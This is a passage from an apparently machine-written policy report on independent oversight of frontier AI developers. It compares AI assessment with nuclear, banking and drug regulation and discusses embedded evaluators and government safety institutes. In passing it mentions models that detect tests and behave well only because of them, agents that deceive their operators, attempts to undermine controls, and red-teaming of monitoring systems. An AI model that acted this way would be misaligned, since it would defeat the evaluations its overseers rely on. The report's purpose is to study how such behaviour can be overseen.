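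Congress questioned whether one person in the programme could know enough about an entire plant, and whether someone in daily contact with the operator would stay objective. Both concerns also apply to AI assessors. The NRC addressed the first by having the resident do general inspections and sending in specialists from its regional offices. It addressed the second mainly by having at least two inspectors at each site and limiting how long they stayed. The limit is now seven years, and the NRC discourages inspectors from attending social activities with plant staff.

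Recruits come from the Navy's nuclear programme, industry and universities. They get further training and must pass an examination before a board of at least three people. At first the NRC created posts faster than it could train recruits to fill them. Greher and colleagues reported that the new posts had depleted the pool of experienced inspectors. Plant operators liked having resident inspectors, partly because they could talk through technical problems with them, but weren't willing to say that the residents had improved safety.

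### The NRC's failures

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though the health effects were very small. Regulators and engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and paid much less attention to small leaks that operators might misread. Confirmatory analysis could hardly have helped, because regulators had no calculation of such an accident to check.

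The NRC has also had trouble checking the calculations it does receive. It sent a special team to the Maine Yankee plant in 1996, and the NRC (1997) listed the adequacy of its own reviews of analytic codes among the issues raised in the team's report. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years.

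The NRC is now losing some of the competence it built. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, and that the people leaving were the most experienced, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The NRC gets most of its money from fees that nuclear companies must pay by law, but Congress still has to approve its budget. Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that it asked for $892.3 million for 2027, about 8% less than in 2026. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that a presidential order also sets an 18-month limit on licensing decisions for new reactors and enforces it by limiting the fees the NRC can recover. The NRC may therefore lose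 income if it takes longer over a difficult design.

NRC officials have also proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, though not for resident inspectors (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). One official defended the cuts by saying that mature programmes produce few findings. That may be right, but inspections might also produce few findings because companies know the inspectors are coming. An NRC staff member told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed.

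### Banking

Bank supervisors had strong legal powers long before they had good models. An examiner can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, examiners work on the premises all year. In 2012, about 110 examiners from two agencies were stationed at JPMorgan Chase. But before the 2008 crisis, supervisors relied heavily on banks' own estimates of risk, including those from internal models that the Basel Committee later found produced uneven results.

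Washington Mutual's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had access to the bank and knew about its problems, but didn't prevent its collapse in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation found that the agency had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies over five years but had not forced the bank to correct them. The bank's fees made up 12 to 15% of the agency's income. A bank could also change its supervisor by changing its charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide had done in 2007 when it moved to the same agency. Congress abolished the agency after the crisis.

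In February 2009 investors didn't know how much more the biggest banks would lose. The Federal Reserve and other agencies began a stress test, which estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists assessed 19 banks in about ten weeks. The banks made the first estimates of their losses, and the supervisors challenged and adjusted them. The supervisors concluded that 10 of the banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital.

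The Fed then built models of its own. A law of 2010 made stress tests annual, and the Fed required large banks to send it detailed data in a standard format, including records of individual loans. By 2012 it could project the banks' losses itself. For a group of loans, the basic calculation is:

expected loss = amount owed × share that defaults × share of the amount lost on default

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of mortgages, and the bank and the Federal Reserve both expect the bank to lose 40% of the amount owed on each loan that defaults. If the bank's model predicts that 5% will default in a recession, the loss is $2 billion. If the Fed's model predicts 8% for the same recession, the loss is $3.2 billion. Since 2020 the Fed's result has directly set part of each bank's capital requirement, so the bank can't lower that part by adopting a more optimistic model.

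To do this, the Fed needs the banks' data, a few hundred specialists at most, and the power to hold banks to its own results. It doesn't have to visit the houses or reconsider the loans. Its funding is secure because it covers its costs from investment income and charges on the largest banks, and Congress doesn't vote on its budget each year. Bank regulators can also pay their staff more than most of the civil service can.

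The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed what the new system could miss. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. It had never been through the Fed's stress test, because Congress and the Fed had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019. The test probably wouldn't have caught the problem anyway, because its scenarios at the time assumed interest rates would fall.

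Examiners had noticed some of the weaknesses, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had underestimated the problems and acted too slowly on the ones they had identified. It also reported that the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law made companies show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and a 1962 law made them show that it worked. The company pays for the trials and gives the FDA the results, including data on individual patients. FDA statisticians can then re-run the analysis and try other reasonable methods to see whether the benefit disappears.

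By the early 1990s the FDA had the legal power to demand evidence but too few people to read it, and reviews often took more than two years. Drug companies wanted faster decisions, so in 1992 they supported the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge them fees to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines. It planned to add about 600 staff in five years.

Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the number of people reviewing new drugs had grown by about three-quarters in the first eight years of user fees. The median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that review times depended on the number of staff, not on whether fees or taxes paid for them, so Congress could probably have achieved the same speed with public money.

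Critics say the fees have made the FDA dependent on the industry. Fees now cover about two-thirds of its spending on regulating human drugs, and the law authorizing them expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. The law limits the dependence by making companies owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and by barring the FDA from collecting fees if Congress cuts its own contribution below a set level. A drug company also can't take its application to a different American regulator, the way Countrywide changed banking regulators.

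The fees still influenced what the FDA focused on. Until 2002 it couldn't spend them on monitoring drugs after approval. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and a large trial in 2000 linked it to heart attacks. The FDA had no power to order a change to the label and spent more than a year negotiating one. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004, and an FDA scientist later estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

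In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the 11 members of its outside panel had voted that the evidence was enough to show that the drug worked. The agency's own statisticians had properly re-analysed the trial data and advised against approval, but senior officials overruled them.

### How the three regulators learned

The three regulators went about it in much the same way.

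| | Nuclear | Banking | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What firms must provide | Safety analyses, and access to the plant | Standard data, and answers to examiners | Full trial results before sale |
| Main source of money | Fees set by law, within a budget Congress approves | The Fed's own income and charges on large banks | Company fees and taxes |
| What the regulator redoes | A sample of accident calculations | Loss projections for large banks | Statistical analysis of trials |
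| What it leaves to the firm | Design, construction and operation | Lending and day-to-day risk management | Running the trials |
| How long the main change took | About 7 years (1974–1981) | About 3 years (2009–2012) | About 9 years (1992–2001) |

The duty to provide information matters most, because the other elements depend on it. The Fed couldn't have built its models without the banks' data, and FDA statisticians would have nothing to re-analyse if companies could keep their trial results private. The duty also puts most of the cost of producing evidence on the firm, so the regulator can be much smaller than the industry it oversees.

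The three regulators have never matched the resources of their industries. Each one redoes the calculations that matter most or look least reliable, rather than repeating all of the firm's work. Their example counts against the asymmetry argument, which relies on the idea that an outsider who can't match a developer's resources can only produce a shallow assessment.

A professional career path takes an agency the longest to build. New inspectors need formal training and experienced colleagues to learn from, which is why the NRC's rapid expansion in 1979 caused trouble and why its recent losses matter. An agency also has to give staff a reason to stay. FEDweek reports that the NRC's inspector general found its retention measures effective, but that hiring took an average of 148 days and a third of the staff was already eligible to retire.

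In most of these failures, someone at the regulator knew about at least part of the problem, but the agency didn't act firmly enough. This happened with the Idaho cooling tests, Washington Mutual, Silicon Valley Bank, Vioxx and Aduhelm. Three Mile Island and the Fed's interest-rate scenarios are better evidence that regulators can lack understanding. This short list can't show which kind of failure is more common, because investigators can document an ignored warning more easily than a danger nobody noticed. Still, more expertise alone would not have prevented several of the worst cases.

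### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Three successful agencies are also a biased sample. Japan's nuclear regulators had access to similar technology, but according to Nilsen they effectively let the operator of the Fukushima plant police itself before the 2011 disaster. The Office of Thrift Supervision had legal powers, steady income and trained examiners but still failed. So a country that copies these arrangements for AI won't necessarily get a competent regulator. The three cases show only that a regulator can become competent while the industry stays ahead of it.

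The nuclear case is also less encouraging than it looks, because the American government had invented much of the technology and owned the laboratories. No government had a similar lead in frontier AI. The Fed and the FDA are closer comparisons, because they used the law to get the evidence they needed from private companies.

The NRC can't melt down a full-size reactor as a test, the Fed can't create a recession to test banks, and the FDA doesn't repeat a company's trials. They work from the firm's records, scaled-down experiments and models. An AI regulator could likewise demand test transcripts, logs and raw scores, re-analyse a sample, and have some of the tests repeated on the developer's machines. METR did this kind of work on a small scale when it found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. Outsiders can't easily re-run an AI developer's tests themselves, because the developer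 holds the model and the computers, but this apparent difference does little to weaken the reply, provided that the law gives the regulator the records.

It also helps that there are only a few frontier developers. The NRC needs about 150 resident inspectors because there are plants all over the country, while two at each of ten AI companies would be 20 people. But a regulator funded by so few companies would depend heavily on each of them. If five developers split its costs equally, each would provide 20% of its income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided to its supervisor. A mandatory levy and a rule against developers choosing their regulator would remove much of the danger, though a handful of rich companies could still lobby Congress to cut the budget.

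High pay at AI developers weakens the reply somewhat, but governments have dealt with pay gaps before. Bankers and drug company scientists also earn more than the officials who examine them. In 2016 Congress let the FDA pay some scientific staff up to the president's salary of $400,000, which falls within the range METR advertises for researchers. At that salary, the 100 assessors in the earlier estimate would cost $40 million a year, less than 5% of the NRC's budget request. Developers can still offer shares worth far more, so a regulator would probably lose many of its best people after a few years. It would have to keep training new ones and could rarely rely on long experience.

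The speed at which AI changes is a more serious problem. Nuclear regulators took seven years to get from their first trial to an inspector at every operating plant, and in that time the basic design of a reactor hardly changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings expire automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. Drugs are easier to regulate because the drug on sale is the same one that was tested in trials. If an AI regulator copied the FDA and approved each product once, many of its approvals would soon be for systems that had since been changed or replaced.

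Resident inspectors are a better model for AI, since they are there when things change. The Fed's 2009 stress test also shows that officials can do a great deal in ten weeks if they can get the data. But those officials had examiners who already knew the banks, and decades of records on how loans go bad. An AI regulator would have to keep rebuilding its tests as models improved, as METR does now. Rapid progress therefore makes it less likely that a regulator will catch up and stay caught up. The case for access still holds, and the pace if anything makes it more urgent to have people in place before an incident.

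The biggest weakness in this reply is that there is no settled theory of how AI systems fail. Nuclear engineers could calculate how much heat a core would produce after shutdown, so they knew what the emergency cooling had to achieve, even though they were wrong about whether it would. Banks have long records of past defaults. AI assessors have no comparable equations or records for an agent that deceives its operators, so they can't easily tell which evidence to re-analyse, and selective re-analysis works only if the regulator chooses the right evidence.

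Doctors often don't know exactly how a drug works, but the FDA can still approve it because a randomised trial compares people who took it with people who did not. Testers can use the same method to find out whether an AI model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task, by giving the model to one group and withholding it from another. The method works less well for testing whether a model itself misbehaves, because a model, unlike a drug, may detect the test and behave well for that reason.

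Developers have no settled theory of how AI systems fail either, so the lack of one doesn't favour self-assessment. It does limit what an AI regulator could honestly claim in its early years. The regulator could say what it had examined and where the developer's evidence was weak, but it could not certify a system as safe with a pass-or-fail measure like a bank's capital ratio. Early nuclear regulators were in a similar position. In 1956 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's expert panel told Congress that deciding whether a reactor's hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

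## Can secondments and embedded assessors transfer knowledge without losing independence?

Regulators in nuclear power, banking and medicines caught up partly by hiring people from the industry and partly by stationing staff inside it. AI assessors can try both, taking on developers' employees permanently or on secondment (a temporary posting) and placing their own staff inside a developer. Both methods bring the assessor closer to the company it examines, which raises the risk of the capture that House staff blamed for the FAA's failures over Boeing.

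### Hiring and borrowing developers' staff

So far, assessors have usually gained developers' knowledge by hiring their staff. The UK AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Recruits like these bring skill at elicitation and a sense of how a company's own tests go wrong. But confidentiality agreements still bind them, and what they know about particular models soon goes out of date. Someone who left Anthropic in the summer of 2025 could not have told METR how much the company's research had sped up by October 2026.

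Secondment should keep the knowledge fresher because new people keep arriving, but the main public schemes leave out the companies that have the knowledge. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits for two years, and extend the loan for two more. The Act doesn't cover loans from companies, so OpenAI could not use it to lend an engineer to a federal testing body.

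The US Defense Department has a separate exchange program that includes companies, with assignments usually lasting three months to two years. The company keeps paying the employee it sends, who is not allowed to see non-public information that would be commercially valuable to the company. Such a rule would make it very hard for an OpenAI engineer to test Anthropic's unreleased models.

The European Commission, which runs the EU AI Office, borrows "seconded national experts", usually for up to four years, while their home employers keep paying their salaries. Those employers are nearly all public bodies, so the scheme brings in more officials from member states than engineers who have trained frontier models. The AI Office gets some technical help from non-profits instead, and METR lists the office among the bodies it assists.

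Some financial regulators borrow staff from industry. The Takeover Panel, which polices company takeovers in the UK, takes many of its case officers on loan from law firms, accountants and investment banks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives accountants, many of them from the big audit firms, two-year fellowships in its chief accountant's office. Secondees in these schemes can step aside from any case involving their own employer, because there are plenty of others.

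Having secondees step aside from assessments of their own employer would hardly help in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. An OpenAI secondee who tested Claude would learn a rival's secrets, and one who tested GPT-6 Astra would be checking their own employer's work. Secondees could still usefully do general work, such as building test software and teaching the assessor's permanent staff how to elicit a model's abilities.

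People who move from an assessor to a developer can take the assessor's secrets with them. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an official from the board that inspects American audit firms, and he brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reworked the files for some of those audits, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty. An AI developer that hired an assessor's employee could learn the test questions in the same way.

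### Assessors inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessment, as Charnock and colleagues record. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside assessors "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI firm that the consultancy Accenture bought in 2026. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership.

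Accenture's yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so it wouldn't depend on Anthropic's fee as a small firm might. Its joint business with Anthropic is more worrying, since a damaging report on Claude could reduce Accenture's sales. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture can probably meet both conditions, but they don't cover a partner with a shared interest in selling the product.

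METR's six staff started under much stronger terms on 15 October. They can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic, a French technology site, adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Anthropic withholds architecture details because METR's staff may also work with other developers, but it says it will generally share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

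These precautions limit how far the knowledge spreads. Clubic reports that METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even those working with Anthropic on other projects. So six people learn a great deal about Anthropic, but the rest of METR and other assessors don't learn the details.

General methods can still spread. METR staff spent three weeks attacking developers' monitoring systems at each of two companies, and on 14 October METR published a proposal for assessing such systems. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another assessment of this kind. A rival assessor could read the proposal and do something similar. Embedding people therefore probably teaches the wider field much more about how to run assessments than about particular models.

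### OpenAI's narrower arrangements

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

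Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyse models' internals to help OpenAI debug training. They will publish some findings but report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who appears earlier as thezvi, compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but the arrangement resembles consultancy more than independent assessment.

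The terms for Apollo and Transluce are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Models and data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with three exclusions | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, with raw reasoning traces; selected tests and transcripts |
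| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce's own report, with redactions and no results on unreleased models |

Transluce's terms ban publishing results about unreleased models. Under those terms, METR could not have published its main estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, because the estimate included models that Anthropic had not released.

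Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this if the logs showed it or OpenAI confirmed it. If the logs didn't show it and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

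Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Employees who are not on the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR proposed. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce also says that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

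OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says the two sides intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to invite them, but noticed that the company tied the scheme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI can meet the accord's terms with far narrower access than Altman offered.

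### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking out on safety or for working with outsiders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

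OpenAI said the three fired employees broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a company statement that an internal investigation had confirmed this. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

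Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to help an assessor might share more than company rules allow, and a company that disliked his views might then enforce those rules unusually strictly. OpenAI's public statements contained too little detail for an outsider to judge. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but six weeks later it signed METR up for more work.

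The three also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Much of the value of embedded assessment comes from conversations with staff, who, as Von Arx puts it, "tell you what you're missing". Employees who don't know which remark to an assessor might get them fired will probably say little. An approved list reduces this uncertainty for the people on it, but it also lets the company know who has been talking. METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff, which would fix that problem. Private interviews would still need a written rule about what staff may share, or employees would be relying on the company's goodwill afterwards.

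### Are six people enough?

Clubic reports that Anthropic defends its scheme by comparing it to bank supervision. A big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers to the public early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

Jacob Krell, a security consultant, thinks the comparison with bank supervision works against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and "decades of examined process", while METR's six assessors see one part of one company's output. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds assessors as its models become more capable.

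The comparison favors Anthropic more than he suggests. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had about 110 resident examiners for about 260,000 employees, or one for every 2,400. METR's six would be spread as thinly if Anthropic had about 14,000 employees. Wang estimated that the 1,386 people who signed a petition to slow AI development were 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. If she is right, those developers employ only about 14,000 to 17,000 people in total, and Anthropic must employ far fewer.

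Krell's point about process is stronger. A bank examiner has a manual, standard data and colleagues who have examined similar loans for years, while METR's team has to design its own tests, and what it examines may change within weeks. The number of AI agents that need checking has also grown much faster than the number of employees, so examiners per employee may be the wrong measure for a company where agents do much of the work.

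OpenAI's scheme involves more assessors than Anthropic's, at least for now. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, more than three times what METR put into its study of research acceleration at Anthropic. But Apollo has a narrower question and less freedom to look beyond it, which is how assessors find problems that nobody thought to ask about. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with the same access as employees who do similar work and a public report at least every quarter. They treat periodic reviews as a stopgap.

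Staff numbers also limit how far the arrangements can expand. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop an assessor's staff from working inside two developers at once. Under that rule, placing six METR people at each of four developers would take 24 of its roughly 35 employees, leaving about 11 to build tests and write up results.

### How capture could happen, and what guards against it

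Evaluators have set out minimum conditions for embedded work through the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard, and in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access, protection from retaliation, and no other significant commercial business between embedded evaluators and the developer. Accenture doesn't meet the last condition. These conditions cover most of the ways a company could influence its assessor, but the evidence for particular safeguards varies widely.

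An assessor who hopes to work for a company has a reason to go easy on it. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the BMJ in 2016 that 15 of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the FDA later worked for or advised drug companies, though this doesn't show that the reviewers had favoured anyone. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found better evidence of favouritism among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of SEC lawyers found that those who left to defend clients against the agency had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because being tough let them show their skill. METR's staff could also gain from finding an embarrassing flaw, since a developer might want to hire the person who found it.

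The usual safeguard is a waiting period. Since 2004, American law has barred senior bank examiners from taking paid work with a bank they supervised in their first year after leaving the regulator, with fines of up to $250,000. Congress acted after an examiner joined Riggs Bank, which he had overseen. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also include "cool off periods", and Charnock and colleagues list them as a way to protect trade secrets. But a contract written to protect a company's secrets might well stop assessors only from joining its rivals, when the public needs them kept from joining the company itself. The patent study shows that the temptation is real, but it did not test waiting periods, so it can't show whether one year is long enough. METR relies on disclosure and on having a colleague check the work of anyone with a conflict.

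**Payment.** The best experiment on any of these safeguards comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with 473 plants for two years. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we don't know how much of the gain came from the pool alone.

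No frontier developer has given up the right to choose its assessors, but Clubic reports that Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for assessments. METR and Transluce already take no payment from the developers they assess. However, OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing and supply devices and workspace, and Transluce had to let OpenAI approve the people it sends.

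Assessors can feel pressure to stay on good terms with developers even when they are unpaid. METR and Redwood Research told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had edited its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by the findings, but said their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

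Critics such as David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that METR isn't really independent of Anthropic because both belong to the same AI safety movement. A shared outlook is harder to guard against than payments from a developer. Bank regulators had a similar problem with examiners who worked inside the same bank for years. In 2009 an internal review for the New York Fed described supervisors as too deferential to the banks, and in 2013 an international panel suggested that the main regulator of national banks reconsider basing so many examiners inside them. Nuclear regulators limit how long each inspector can stay at a plant, and an AI assessor with enough staff could rotate them too.

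A legal right of access would remove a developer's power to shut an assessor out. Inspectors in banking and nuclear power already have this right, and it has long given them access, though Washington Mutual's supervisor had it and was still lenient. Without a law, assessors have to rely on publicity and appeals. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Asking can work even without such terms. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood complained about gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts on their last visit.

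Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, fearing that findings would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had softened in some of the talks. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work, which would defeat the purpose of private interviews.

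Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions. It reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports until it knows them better. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over full reports, redacts confidential information as standard practice, and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. But Reuters saw a contract that lets a developer block publication of confidential information, and a developer that decides what counts as confidential can use such a clause broadly.

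METR's contract with Anthropic limits redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance and lets METR object publicly to a redaction. METR's November report was the first real test of this compromise. Anthropic could not block an unwelcome conclusion, but it could remove much of the evidence for it, and a public objection can't prove that the redacted passage mattered.

Someone with no stake in the company could check the redactions in an assessor's report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, but it is part of OpenAI's foundation. Charnock and colleagues would also send serious unresolved concerns to a government body. Drug reviewers and bank examiners routinely see trade secrets they may not publish, so a public official could read the full report and tell the public whether the redactions hid anything besides commercial secrets.

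## Can publicly funded bodies test frontier systems well enough?

Public officials can judge what a developer removed from an assessor's report only if their government employs people who understand frontier AI. The UK has gone furthest in hiring them. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is the world's best-funded agency for testing the newest models, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint.

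### How the UK built its institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of development surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. That November he announced the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

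The AI Security Institute (AISI) now gets £66 million a year, about $88 million, and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. The technical staff alone are about three times as many as METR's whole staff and match the earlier rough estimate of 100 assessors for ten developers, though many of AISI's people do research instead of testing new models.

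Staff at the institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), less than the lowest base salary METR advertises for researchers. The Star reports that many of these staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty" in government. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and may have been worth $900 billion by May 2026.

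In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing and research and for developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, this would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60%.

### What other governments have

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of AISI's budget. It has published comparisons of Chinese and American models, but it has also sought help with testing from private companies. In February 2025 it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to developers. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which it called "costly and time-consuming".

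Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. If CAISI had relied on Scale to test models from Meta or its rivals, one of the developers would have owned nearly half of the tester. Outsourcing may save money, but the government can't control who owns the contractor.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the European Commission sought contractors to help evaluate the most serious risks. The office's advantage is that it is backed by legal powers AISI lacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, require access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

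In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. The government had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, or less than US$8 million a year if spread over five years. The centre has led other countries' institutes in joint tests of how models behave in languages other than English. This is a sensible use of a small budget, since developers test mainly in English, but a centre of this size could not examine every new frontier model.

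The UK has the most money and technical staff for testing, and the EU has the strongest powers, but no government has yet combined the two.

### Tests that models soon outgrew

AISI has published more on hacking than on most other risks. For one of its main tests, it built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a skilled person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

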